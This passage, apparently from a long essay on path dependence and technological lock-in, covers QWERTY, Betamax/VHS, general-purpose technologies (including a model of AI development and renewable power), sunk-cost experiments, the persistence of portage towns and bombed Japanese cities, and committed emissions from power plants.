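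Arthur also assumed that the benefit of more adopters never stops growing. If it instead stopped growing after 20 adopters, it would be worth at most 2, which is less than the preference of 3, so neither kind of adopter would ever switch and both technologies would survive. Some technologies get worse as more people use them. Hydroelectric power, for instance, becomes more expensive as builders use up the best sites for dams. Arthur expected such technologies to share the market. In cotton spinning, two kinds of machine shared the market until the 1920s because manufacturers had access to different grades of cotton.

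### The QWERTY keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes the most famous example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867 and spent the next six years improving the machine, rearranging the keys partly to stop the metal typebars from jamming. Remington took over manufacture in 1873, but sales were slow, and at the start of the 1880s there were probably only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Competitors soon sold typewriters without typebars, some of them with the "Ideal" layout, whose middle row, DHIATENSOR, could spell more than 70% of English words. Even so, by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

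David attributes this to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's layout from the start. Offices wanted machines that typists already knew, and typists learned the layout they expected to find in offices. Trained typists could not easily change to another layout, but newer mechanisms worked with any arrangement of keys, so manufacturers changed their machines to suit the typists. This combines a network effect with a sunk cost, because the time typists had spent learning the layout kept it in use.

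In 1932 August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented a new keyboard layout, which its supporters said was much faster. David cites US Navy experiments of the 1940s in which the extra speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. He concludes that competition had driven the industry too early into "standardization on the wrong system". Lewin (2001) reviews the dispute that followed in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, and notes that David's article became a standard case in the study of path dependence.

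Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) challenged the evidence that Dvorak's layout was better in *The Fable of the Keys*. They argued that the Navy experiment was poorly controlled and that Dvorak, who was a naval officer during the war, may have been involved in it. They also described a test that Earle Strong ran for the US government in 1956. Ten QWERTY typists who switched to Dvorak needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. When Strong then gave them and a group of QWERTY typists further training, the QWERTY group improved more.

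David's own figure also weakens his argument that employers had little reason to pay for a skill typists could take to another job. The argument would be a good one if the training took years to repay, but an employer who recovered the cost in ten days would need to keep a typist only a little longer to make a profit. It seems more likely that the gain was much smaller than the Navy reported. Nearly every computer can now switch to the Dvorak layout for free, and few people use it. They have little need to worry about which machines other people own, so the effort of learning a new layout for a small benefit probably deters them more.

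Some experimental evidence also counts against lasting lock-in. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for it in laboratory markets in 2009 and found no case of participants staying with an inferior product. But a few people in a laboratory can coordinate more easily than millions of typists, so this is only modest evidence about large markets. QWERTY is now a weak example of people being stuck with something clearly worse. That does not refute Arthur's model, which showed only that such an outcome was possible.

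### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis complain that writers often treat evidence that the past matters as evidence of a mistake. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but nobody has reason to regret it. In the second, people later learn that another choice would have been better, but could not have known this at the time. In the third, people knew of a better, feasible option and did not take it. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), written for general readers, similarly argues that although some things obviously last, this does not show that people are stuck with choices that no longer suit them.

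The power plant illustrates all three degrees of path dependence. If the harm is 10, building the plant is the right decision, and its long life is path dependence of the first degree. If a harm of 50 becomes known only after construction, the company made a reasonable decision that turned out badly, which is the second degree. If the official knew about the harm of 50 and gave permission anyway, the loss was avoidable, which is the third. The plant stays open in all three cases, so its continued operation doesn't show whether the original decision was sound.

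Liebowitz and Margolis's main historical example is the competition between the home video formats Betamax and VHS. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years, but its first tapes lasted only an hour. RCA began selling a VHS machine with four-hour tapes in the summer of 1977, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. According to Liebowitz and Margolis, the formats were otherwise very similar, and buyers wanted longer recordings. In Arthur's terms, the preference for longer tapes outweighed Betamax's early lead. The case is good evidence that an early lead can be too small to decide the outcome, but weaker evidence about a technology that almost everyone already owns.

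Liebowitz and Margolis set a demanding standard for avoidable error. They consider an existing arrangement efficient if getting everyone to switch would cost more than the switch is worth. Someone who applied this standard strictly could excuse almost any outcome by saying that a switch would have cost too much to organise. Their argument that markets tend to correct mistakes also relies on profit. An inventor can charge buyers for a better video recorder, but she has no similar way to charge people who live near a power plant for cleaner air. Markets may therefore fail to correct technologies that harm people other than their users, even if they rarely leave users with the wrong product.

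### When lock-in breaks

In Arthur's model, adopters cannot wait for a technology to improve, and their payoffs depend only on earlier choices, so they have no reason to consider what later adopters will do. Nobody owns technology A or B, or can offer early customers a discount. Arthur made these assumptions to keep the model simple. Relaxing them can make lock-in easier to break, but sometimes makes it harder.

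Liebowitz and Margolis examine an example of Arthur's in which the first adopter would get 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B. B's payoff rises faster as more people adopt it, so B is better for everyone if it has more than 30 adopters. Arthur's adopters all choose A because A always gives the next person a higher payoff. But if each person's payoff depends on the final number of users, and everyone knows this and expects a large market, they can all choose B from the start. If everyone expects A to win, however, choosing A is also sensible, because a lone user of B would get just 4. Expectations can therefore lead to either outcome, and Arthur noted that even rational expectations about other people's choices can make lock-in worse.

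An owner can influence those expectations. Liebowitz and Margolis compare the two technologies to two towns, where each business gains from having others nearby. The main landowner in the better town can offer cheap leases to the first arrivals and recover the money through higher rents later. A patent owner can do the same with low early prices. The owner must be able to afford the early losses and expect to collect enough of the later gains.

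A converter lets users of one technology share the benefits of another's network. The rotary converter did this for direct and alternating current. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a converter gives each user 80% of the benefit of the other technology's users. A lead of 100 is then worth only 2 to a new adopter instead of 10, so S adopters return to B without a subsidy. The lead needed for lock-in rises from 30 to 150. Converters do not always help the newer technology. When typewriter makers offered QWERTY as an option on machines designed for other layouts, they made it easier for everyone to keep using QWERTY.

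A large buyer can change the outcome with one decision. If A leads by 100 and a single buyer orders 130 units of B, B is 30 ahead and every later adopter will choose it. David points out that the wartime Navy, not a typical employer, experimented with retraining typists. A government can go further and make everyone switch together. In September 1967, Sweden moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in a single morning. Subsidies to individual drivers could not have achieved this, because the first drivers to switch would have faced oncoming traffic.

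### Complementary investments

Complementary investments affect the decision to build the next version of a technology. Suppose that, since the first power plant opened, local factories have bought machines that run on electricity, so they will now pay 210 for the output of a second plant instead of 150. The gain from the second plant rises from 20 to 210 − 30 − 100 = 80. An objection worth 50 would have stopped the second plant before the factories bought the machines but no longer would, even though the company has not yet spent anything on the second plant.

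Unlike sunk costs, complementary investments create pressure for further development. Money already spent on a plant makes it worth running but adds nothing to the value of a second plant. The factories' machines make the second plant more valuable, because their owners will get more out of them if it is built. The owners will probably also lobby for it.

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies*, examine this relationship on a larger scale. A general-purpose technology is used in many industries, has a lot of room for improvement, and makes its users' own innovation more productive. Their examples include the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors. Better chips make it worthwhile to write more demanding software, and more software in turn makes it worthwhile to design better chips.

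Suppose the total value of a technology is *qk*, where *q* is its quality and *k* is the number of applications that people have built for it. Raising the quality from 1 to 2 adds 20 to the total if there are 20 applications, but 50 if there are 50. If the improvement costs 30 to develop, nobody will pay for it when there are 20 applications, but it yields a net gain of 20 when there are 50. The improvement also doubles the value of adding another application, from 1 to 2, so people will build more of them, which increases the return on the next improvement.

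The same feedback can slow development. If a law or a shortage convinces people that quality will stay at 1, they will build fewer applications, and the next improvement will be worth less. Early restraint can therefore reduce later pressure to develop, much as early investment increases it. The effect depends on whether people believe the limit will last. If they expect it to end within a year, they may go on building applications.

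Bresnahan and Trajtenberg thought that a market would usually develop general-purpose technologies too slowly. A chip designer cannot collect all the gains that software firms make from a better chip, and a software firm ignores the benefits of its programs to the chip designer and other software firms. Each may wait for the other to invest first. They saw large buyers as one solution, and pointed to the American military and space agencies that bought early semiconductors. Complementary investments strengthen the case for the next version of a technology, but someone still has to find it profitable or be willing to pay for it.

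Complements also influence the direction of development. A typist's training makes a better QWERTY typewriter more valuable to her, but not one with a different layout. Specialised complements like this help successors that are compatible with the existing technology and hold back others. More general complements leave the direction open. The factories' machines will run on electricity from any source, so their owners want more power but have no particular reason to prefer the plant that harms its neighbours. An official who objects to that plant can meet their demand by approving a clean one. This is harder when the complements are specific to one fuel, which is part of what Unruh describes in *Understanding carbon lock-in*.

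*Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) models AI development as a game in which a government first chooses how much renewable power to make available to a developer, and the developer then chooses how capable a system to build. Capability *x* runs from 0 to 1 and requires energy in proportion to *x*^(1+α), so doubling capability doubles the energy needed if α is 0 and quadruples it if α is 1. The renewable power is a complementary investment because it lowers the cost of additional capability.

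In Gui and Dai's model, the outcome depends on whether the market value of greater capability grows as fast as the energy needed to achieve it. If it does, the developer builds the most capable system it can, even when some of the electricity comes from fossil fuels. Extra renewable power may then support more AI development without eliminating fossil fuel use. If energy needs grow faster than market value, the cost of energy holds the developer back, and renewable power makes further capability cheaper while also reducing emissions. Gui and Dai think the first case may describe today's most advanced systems. Their model covers a single period, so it cannot show investment building up over many years, and their case study uses calibrated figures rather than evidence of what developers did when new power became available. Still, the model suggests that if a government responds to an objection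 to AI's emissions only by providing clean power, without limiting fossil fuel use, the developer may build a more capable system and continue to burn fossil fuels.

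## Experiments on sunk costs and the decision to continue

Keeping the power plant open in the economic model was rational, because running it was worth more than scrapping it. Psychologists have investigated whether people also continue projects that future returns do not justify, because they have already spent money on them or would have to admit a bad decision. If they do, established technologies will be harder to stop than the economic models imply, and firms will sometimes fund further development that a newcomer would not.

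### Research money after a failure

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play the financial officer of a struggling company. Some chose whether the consumer products or industrial products division would receive $10 million for research. Others read that a different officer had already chosen. All the students saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or declined further while the other did the opposite. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

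Students who had picked the failing division themselves gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave an average of between $8 million and $9.5 million to the division first chosen. Staw concluded that people put more into a failing choice to justify having made it. The same $10 million had already been spent in every version of the story, so the experiment tested the effect of responsibility, not of sunk money.

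In *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 400 Americans recruited online. The table shows the average amount (in millions of dollars, out of 20) that participants allocated to the division chosen first.

| Who made the first choice | Division recovered | Division declined |
|---|---|---|
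| The participant | 11.49 | 8.41 |
| Another officer | 9.02 | 6.99 |

Responsibility again led people to give more money, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation compared with about 0.5 in the original. But people gave less after a failure than after a success, the opposite of what Staw had found, and there was no evidence that responsibility mattered more after a failure. Even participants who had picked the failing division gave it less than half of the new money.

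Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers, in Economics and Business Review (2021), found no effect of responsibility among 365 Polish speakers, who gave more to whichever division was doing better. The researchers had left out a step in which Staw's students wrote a short defence of their first choice. That step may be important if the effect comes from a need to justify oneself, so the study tested Staw's explanation less directly than the American replication did.

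Another possibility is that people who choose an option tend to like it more. In two experiments reported in *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009), participants who preferred the initial choice but had not made it reinvested about as much as those who had. Once the researchers accounted for preferences, responsibility for the initial choice had no further effect. An engineer who believes in a reactor design may therefore keep supporting it whether or not she approved it.

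### Theatre tickets and an unfinished plane

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) tested whether the amount people paid for theater tickets affected how many they used. At the Ohio University Theater, a ticket seller charged the first 60 people who asked for a $15 season ticket either the full price, $2 less or $7 less, in random order. The researchers left out six people buying as couples and counted the tickets that the other 54 used. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those who got $2 off and 3.29 for those who got $7 off. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

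Prices were assigned at random, so the result is unlikely to be explained by keener theatregoers paying more. But the evidence is weak, because both comparisons passed the usual 5% threshold only in a one-sided test, which considers only differences in the predicted direction, and the larger discount had no larger effect than the smaller one. The effect also faded after about six months. A power station lasts for decades, so an effect this brief might discourage managers from closing it only in its early years, although seeing what it cost whenever they read the accounts could make the effect last longer.

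In Arkes and Blumer's best-known questionnaire, students imagined running an airline that had put $10 million into developing a plane that radar could not detect. The project was 90% complete when a rival began selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the research funds to finish the plane. Another group read that the company had spent nothing so far and that an employee wanted to use its last $1 million of research funds to build such a plane. Only 10 of the 60 students in this group agreed.

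The difference is very large, but the two stories differ in more than past spending. A plane that is 90% complete is much more likely to fly than one an employee proposes to build from nothing for $1 million. Arkes and Blumer worried that students might expect a cheap, inferior plane, so they raised the proposed budget to $10 million in another version, and again 10 of 60 agreed. But these students had to spend about ten times as much as the first group to get a plane, which is a good reason to refuse. In experiments published in 1993, Donald Conlon and Howard Garland separately varied the money spent and the share of the work completed. People's willingness to continue depended strongly on how much of the work was complete and little on the amount already spent.

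People may also continue because past spending makes them too optimistic. In a variant of the aircraft question, students who had already invested put the plane's chance of financial success at 41%, compared with 34% among those who had not. But in *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, Arkes and Hutzel told some participants the exact chance of success and still found the effect, so optimism cannot be the whole explanation. People probably also continue because they dislike waste. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three of Arkes's later experiments on this and confirmed two, in one of which participants rated avoiding waste as their most important reason.

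Learning about sunk costs did not seem to make students less swayed by them. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine that they had paid for two ski trips, could go on only one, and would enjoy the cheaper one more. About a third chose the more expensive trip, and the share was similar among economics students who had covered sunk costs in lectures that semester. In an earlier run with the same wording, however, 54% had chosen the more expensive trip, so the size of the effect varied a lot.

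Results with real stakes are mixed. Białek and colleagues describe an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same people showed a sunk-cost effect in hypothetical stories and the reverse in a behavioural task. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had people work to earn a lottery and then offered to exchange it for a strictly better one, but 23% kept the worse lottery. The researchers attributed about a third of the effect to a tendency to overvalue what one already owns.

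Sunk time may affect decisions less reliably than sunk money. In *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated experiments from 2001 and found that the results for money mostly held up, while those for time were less stable. This matters for Hughes's point about acquired skills. An engineer may defend an old process mainly because her skill will still earn her a salary, rather than because she spent twenty years learning it.

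### When continuing is reasonable

Continuing with a disappointing project is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose the next stage of a project costs £10 million and has a one in four chance of success. If it succeeds, the firm can spend another £20 million and earn £80 million, a gain of £60 million. If it fails, the firm can stop. The stage is worth paying for because a one in four chance of gaining £60 million is worth £15 million on average, £5 million more than the stage costs. A critic who assumed that the firm would spend the full £30 million whatever happened would expect earnings of only £20 million, a loss of £10 million, and call the project a waste. The two estimates differ by £15 million, which is the value of being able to stop.

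People also learn while they wait or work. Someone who has waited a long time for a bus may have good reason to wait a little longer, since the bus is probably closer than when she arrived. Persistence can also help a person's reputation. Experimenters have found that observers entrust more money to people who stick with a losing course of action, so a manager may gain from persisting even if her company does not. Limited funds can be another reason to continue, because a firm that has spent most of its budget may have enough left to finish the old project but not to start a better one.

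The experiments rule out these explanations to different degrees. In the lottery experiment, people did not need to keep the worse lottery to learn anything or leave a later choice open, and they could switch without spare money. Some may have failed to see that the other lottery was better, since capacity for cognitive reflection helped predict who kept the worse one. In the theatre experiment, full-price buyers had less money left for other entertainment, but the $2 discount was worth only about six cents a week. The aircraft story rules out much less, because a company might finish its plane to keep skilled engineers or to show customers that it completes what it starts.

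In Staw's experiment, students who had made the first choice gave more money than students who had not. Both groups saw the same company results, so learning and limited funds cannot easily explain the difference. Concern for reputation can explain it, because a financial officer admits an error when she abandons her own decision but not when she abandons a predecessor's. That admission would hurt her in a real company, so continuing to fund her choice could make sense for her even if it were bad for the shareholders.

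### Firms and public projects

These explanations are harder to separate in real projects. In 1981, Senators Denton and Sasser argued that stopping the Tennessee–Tombigbee Waterway, a canal joining two river systems, would waste the money already invested, which Denton put at $1.1 billion. Arkes and Blumer quote both men as examples of sunk-cost reasoning but accept that they may have had other motives. Denton represented Alabama and Sasser Tennessee, and both states stood to gain from the canal.

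Arkes and Blumer also quote a nuclear industry executive who, in 1981, recommended starting new plants before opponents noticed. By the time opponents challenged the licence, he said, there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". The psychologists call this reasoning irrational, but the plan could also work on rational officials if the money were spent early enough, as with the half-finished power plant in the economic model.

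*In Too Deep*, the economist Marius Guenzel's study of company takeovers, separates the effect of past costs from that of future returns. In some takeovers, the buyer agrees to pay with a fixed number of its own shares. If the whole stock market then rises before the deal closes, those shares become more valuable, and the buyer pays more for the same business. Buyers who paid more for this reason were less likely to sell the business later. Going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of these cost changes reduced the rate of sale by 8–9%, for example from 10% to about 9%. The effect was concentrated in years when the chief executive who had made the deal was still in charge.

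Barry Staw and Ha Hoang found a similar pattern in professional basketball. Teams gave more playing time to players they had picked early in the annual draft, even after the researchers accounted for the players' performance. Early picks might have had more promise that the statistics missed. In 1999, Colin Camerer and Roberto Weber took better account of what teams had reason to expect and still found an effect, but a smaller one.

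These studies are a better guide to industry than the theatre-ticket experiment because they examined experienced managers making decisions that involved a lot of money. But a chief executive can sell one business, while changing a power system requires the consent of many lenders, regulators and customers. Some of them will have no past decision to defend and may push for change. Competition also limits the damage from sunk-cost thinking, since a firm that keeps a bad process can lose customers to one that never adopted it. The evidence suggests that sunk costs and personal responsibility add modestly to the persistence of large systems, but results from individuals can't be applied directly to a whole industry.

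In most of these experiments the bad news was financial, so they reveal little about whether past spending also weakens moral objections. Meyers, Białek and colleagues tested this more directly in *Wronging past rights* (2019). Their participants were more willing to go ahead with a harmful and pointless act, and judged it more acceptable, when someone had already invested in it. This is some evidence that sunk costs can influence moral judgement, but the participants were reacting to short stories about acts they would never have to carry out. They also could not hear from anyone harmed, as people who live near a real plant can.

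### Changing who decides and when to stop

If people favour projects they approved themselves, one obvious remedy is to let someone else decide whether to continue. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this in a working organisation and found that the evidence supported it under some conditions. Guenzel's study of takeovers is also consistent with it, since the effect was concentrated in the years before the chief executive left. Experiments are less encouraging. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, classes Schultze and Schulz-Hardt's 2022 test of changing responsibility as mixed.

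A new decision-maker may also continue a predecessor's commitment. In the three studies of *Vicarious entrapment*, people who took the perspective of the first decision-maker, or whose interests were linked to that person's, put more into the earlier investment. Olivola (2018) ran eight experiments with 6,076 people to test whether other people's sunk costs affect decisions. As Białek and colleagues recount, participants were more likely to go on eating a bland cake if someone else had put time, effort and money into it. A ministry that replaces the head of a failing reactor programme with his deputy may therefore change very little. It would probably do better to appoint an outsider with no strong preference for the design.

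Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several other remedies and found three that worked best: setting minimum targets in advance and changing course if the project missed them, judging managers on how they reached a decision instead of how it turned out, and making failure less threatening. According to FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues later failed to reproduce the benefit of judging managers on their decision process, even when they strengthened the method in a second experiment. That entry lists no attempt to replicate the result for minimum targets, so they are promising but still have little evidence behind them.

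Strict limits can also stop good projects. In experiments by Chip Heath, people who had set a budget often stopped once they had spent it, even when the next payment would have brought in more than it cost. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that an earlier failure affected how the managers handled the next project, and that the effect depended on whether they had kept a bad project going or dropped a promising one too soon.

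Stopping rules have another problem, which remains even if people ignore sunk costs. Suppose the owner of the power plant promises to abandon construction if researchers discover a harm worth £50 million. They discover it when the plant is half built and, before counting the harm, finishing is worth £60 million more than stopping. The owner now has a good reason to ask for an exception, and an official who considers only future costs and benefits would grant it. For the rule to work, the official must either be willing to accept a £10 million loss on this plant so that the next owner believes the rule will be enforced, or require the research before construction begins.

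## Measuring persistence in cities, roads and energy systems

Cities and power systems last for generations, far longer than a laboratory experiment, so economists study why they persist by looking for events that removed one possible cause and left the others unchanged. Many study cities, where natural advantages such as a harbour mix with the advantages of having people and businesses nearby. *Geography and Space in Recent Economic History* (Wolf, 2025) explains that in models Paul Krugman introduced in 1991, one firm's choice of location can set off the growth of an industrial region. An accident can then have lasting effects, as in Arthur's model of competing technologies.

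### Towns at the portages

A portage is a place where people had to carry boats or cargo overland, often to get around rapids. In colonial Virginia, tobacco growers above the falls of the James River sent their crop down in canoe-like boats. Ocean-going ships coming upriver could not get past the falls, so traders met there. Financial services followed, and the place became Richmond. In the nineteenth century, canals and railways made the stop unnecessary.

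Bleakley and Lin (2012), in *Portage and Path Dependence*, tested whether such towns outlived their purpose. Rivers in the American South-East have their last rapids before the sea at the fall line, where the uplands meet the coastal plain. Bleakley and Lin counted every point where a major river crosses this line as a portage, even if they could not confirm that anyone had traded there. This avoids the main weakness of Hughes's cases, which he chose because the systems had grown. They then compared areas within 15 miles of a portage with other areas in the same river basin, controlling for proximity to rivers and to the fall line.

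In 2000, counties near a portage had about two and a half times the population density of comparable counties, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 to 4 times. Smaller areas near a portage, measured by census tract, were about three times as dense, and satellites recorded about two-thirds more light at night. (Bleakley and Lin report differences of 50% to 110%, but these are differences in logarithms, which understate gaps this large when read as percentages.) Portages that once had more trade also have more people now. A river basin 10% larger above the falls, which would have held more farmers with crops to sell, is associated with a density about 4% higher today. The Mississippi is too large to form rapids where it crosses the fall line, and there is no city there.

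The average fall-line county's share of the water-transport jobs along its river fell from 13.1% in 1880 to 2.6% in 1930. But portage towns didn't shrink relative to other places. The density gap between portage counties and the rest was about 58% wider in 1950–2000 than in 1790–1870. Portage towns outgrew places that had been equally dense in the late nineteenth century, and from about 1930 they grew at the same rate as similarly dense places. Some residents had expected their towns to suffer. In 1844, a business directory in Louisville, Kentucky, condemned the new canal around the local falls as a private gain at public expense.

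Sunk costs in old houses and railways do not appear to be the main reason people stayed at the portages. Little of today's housing dates from the portage era, and the share that does is smaller at portages than elsewhere. Bleakley and Lin also checked nineteenth-century railways, literacy, water power and the mix of industries, and none accounted for more than about a quarter of the modern difference. They think people and firms want to be near each other, so they gather where a town already exists. They could not rule out some large asset that they had failed to measure. In the abstract of a later article, which Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* reprints, they are more confident that old capital is not the explanation.

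These results are evidence of growth as well as persistence, because people kept making new investments in places that had lost their original advantage. The towns grew while the portage trade died out, and Richmond's residents found other work. A community built around a technology can therefore flourish after giving it up, which should make restraint look less harmful to the people whose jobs depend on the technology, at least if they have time to adjust.

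### Japan's bombed cities

Canals removed the portage towns' natural advantage but left their people and buildings. The Allied bombing of Japan did roughly the reverse, destroying almost half the buildings in 66 cities and killing about 300,000 people but leaving the harbours, rivers and plains. Davis and Weinstein used the bombing in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002) to test whether a temporary shock can permanently change where people live. They had population figures for 303 cities, about 80% of which were almost untouched.

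Davis and Weinstein asked whether cities that lost more people between 1940 and 1947 grew faster afterwards. Population also changed for reasons unrelated to the war, so they used deaths and destroyed buildings per resident to isolate the effect of bombing. A coefficient of 0 would mean the loss was permanent, and −1 would mean the city recovered completely. The estimate for growth up to 1960 was −1.05. However, American planners might have happened to bomb faster-growing cities more heavily, and those cities would have grown quickly after the war anyway. After Davis and Weinstein controlled for pre-war growth, the estimate was −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965.

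On these figures, a city whose growth was cut by 20 percentage points by bombing would have regained about 15 of those points by 1960 and all 20 by 1965. The 1965 estimate has a margin of error of about 30% of the loss in either direction, so a recovery of only 70% would also fit the data. Government reconstruction money seems to have made little difference. In Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, it accounted for less than one percentage point of each city's growth, which ranged from 55% to 96%.

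The study is evidence against path dependence. If only earlier accidents had put Japan's cities where they were, a shock this large should have moved at least some of them. The atomic bomb destroyed more than two-thirds of Hiroshima's built-up area and killed about a fifth of its people. Other cities of similar size were close enough to take over its business, yet Hiroshima returned to its pre-war growth trend, though somewhat later than most cities. Davis and Weinstein concluded that natural advantages mainly determine which parts of Japan are densely settled. They thought the benefits of being near other people and firms help explain why population became more concentrated as the country industrialised.

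But people could also have returned because of the cities' history. In the cities with casualties, deaths averaged only about 1% of the population, and most of the people who left were refugees with homes, relatives and jobs to return to. Davis and Weinstein reply that returning refugees cannot account for the recovery of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where too many people had died. That is a good reply about refugees, but it leaves out newcomers. Bombs can destroy a city's buildings without changing what people expect of its future. If newcomers still expected Hiroshima to recover, they had a reason to move there, and by moving there they helped it recover.

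Differences in geography may also explain why the two studies' results differ. Bleakley and Lin suggest that Japan's varied terrain makes some sites much better than others, while the flatter American South and Midwest had many sites that were about equally good. An accident can determine where a town grows if two sites are equally good, but it has much less influence if one is on a mountainside.

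### Later studies of shocks

Lin and Rauch (2020) review the research that followed in *What Future for History Dependence in Spatial Economics?* Studies of wartime bombing in Germany and Vietnam also found that places recovered. But Germany's main air hub moved from Berlin to Frankfurt after the country was divided, and it did not move back after reunification. When the American Civil War cut off Britain's cotton supply, towns that spun cotton lost population compared with towns that worked wool or linen, and the loss lasted well beyond the war. Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti found that the Tennessee Valley Authority, which took over the dam at Muscle Shoals, increased manufacturing in its region long after federal subsidies had ended.

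Temporary shocks seldom permanently changed the fortunes of whole cities, but they more often changed which industries a city had or which neighbourhoods were poor. A technology is more like an industry than a city, because an industry can disappear while the city survives, as when a town loses its cotton mills. So it would be risky to infer from Hiroshima's recovery that a technology would return after an interruption.

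Persistence can also hold back growth. After the Roman Empire fell, towns in England collapsed, while towns in France survived. River and coastal trade later became more important. The English built their new towns near navigable water, but many French towns stayed at their inland Roman sites and grew less. Nobody in Roman Gaul could have foreseen this, so Liebowitz and Margolis would call it second-degree path dependence. The comparison suggests that the English gained from being able to choose again, though only after centuries in which they had hardly any towns.

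A lasting effect does not prove that a different outcome would have been equally stable. In *Persistence and Path Dependence in the Spatial Economy*, Allen and Donaldson show that a temporary shock can have very long-lasting or even permanent effects in a model that allows only one equilibrium at a time. In their model fitted to American data from 1800 to 2000, small shocks still had effects centuries later. A reformer therefore can't assume, just because history has influenced a system, that one well-timed push would move it to a new self-sustaining arrangement.

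### Carbon lock-in

Power stations wear out much sooner than cities, but Unruh argued that a fossil-fuel system can outlast its equipment because technology and institutions support each other. He called this a techno-institutional complex. For example, a regulator lets an electricity company earn a return on whatever it invests, so the company builds large power stations. Larger stations make electricity cheaper, so households and factories buy more machines that use it. Demand then rises, and the regulator approves more stations. Universities also train engineers whose careers depend on the industry.

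American roads had a similar arrangement. From 1956, federal petrol taxes went into a Highway Trust Fund that paid for new roads. The new roads led people to drive more, which raised more tax for roads. In 1973 Congress allowed cities to spend some highway money on public transport, which weakened the financial part of this loop while leaving existing roads in place.

Unruh's account explains why replacing one worn-out plant may not change the system, but it does not measure the strength of lock-in. Almost any coal plant still operating would be consistent with it. Gui and Dai object that if lock-in were so powerful, energy transitions should not happen at all. An estimate of lock-in therefore has to include plants that closed as well as those still operating.

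### Committed emissions from one power plant

Researchers have tried to put a number on part of this lock-in by adding up committed emissions, the carbon dioxide that existing equipment will release if people keep using it as they have in the past. For a power plant, the calculation is:

committed emissions = capacity × hours in a year × share of capacity used × emissions per unit of electricity × remaining years

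A 600-megawatt coal plant that opened in 2010 would generate 600 × 8,760 = 5.26 million megawatt-hours a year at full power. At 55% of capacity, it would generate 2.89 million. If it emits 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, that comes to 2.6 million tonnes a year. With an assumed life of 40 years, the plant has 24 years left in 2026, so its committed emissions are 2.6 × 24, or about 62 million tonnes. The table shows how the total changes with other assumptions.

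| Age at closure | Remaining years | Share of capacity used | Committed emissions (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 24 | 55% | 62 |
| 50 | 34 | 55% | 88 |
| 30 | 14 | 55% | 36 |
| 40 | 24 | 30% | 34 |
| 30 | 14 | 30% | 20 |

The boilers and turbines are the same in every row, but the highest total is more than four times the lowest because of what the owner, customers and government might do over the next few decades.

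Dan Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target*, did this for the whole world, including vehicles, factories and buildings as well as power plants. They estimated that equipment existing in 2018 would emit about 658 billion tonnes if people used it as they had historically. By their figures, the world could emit another 420–580 billion tonnes and still have a reasonable chance of keeping warming to 1.5 °C. But their estimate for existing equipment ranged from 226 to 1,479 billion tonnes, depending on how long it lasted and how heavily people used it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2022 assessment gave a similar central figure of 660 billion tonnes, with a range of 460 to 890.

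Tong and colleagues' total is best read as a measure of how much people would have to change to avoid the emissions, rather than as a forecast. The emissions are called "committed," but nobody has made a binding promise to burn the fuel. The team concluded that owners might have to retire equipment early or fit it with carbon capture.

Owners sometimes close plants very early. The Swedish energy company Vattenfall opened a coal plant at Moorburg, in Hamburg, in 2015, at a cost of about €3 billion. It stopped selling power from the plant in early 2021, after winning compensation in a government auction for companies willing to close coal plants. Under the assumption of a 40-year lifetime, Moorburg would have run for another 34 years. Other plants run for longer than 40 years. Britain's last coal plant, Ratcliffe-on-Soar, began generating in the late 1960s and closed in September 2024. Use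 can also fall long before a plant closes. American coal plants ran at about two-thirds of their capacity in 2010 but only about 40% in 2020, largely because gas had become cheaper.

Committed emissions from existing equipment come from its continued operation. Emissions from proposed power plants depend on continued development, and Tong and colleagues calculated separately that these plants would add about 188 billion tonnes if built. Many of these projects turned out to be easy to stop. In 2021 the climate think tank E3G calculated that the global pipeline of proposed coal plants had shrunk by 76% since 2015, mainly through cancellations. Developers in China, however, began building 94.5 gigawatts of coal capacity in 2024, the most in almost a decade, according to the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air and Global Energy Monitor. Both China and the countries that cancelled their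 projects already had coal plants, mines and trained workers, so having a coal industry does not by itself determine whether a country will expand it.

### Sweden changes sides

In 1967 Sweden switched to driving on the right, ending about as strong a lock-in as there could be. Drivers in neighbouring Norway and Finland already kept to the right, and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, which suits right-hand traffic. When Swedes drove on the left, this put the driver near the verge, so on a narrow road they had to pull far out to see whether it was safe to overtake.

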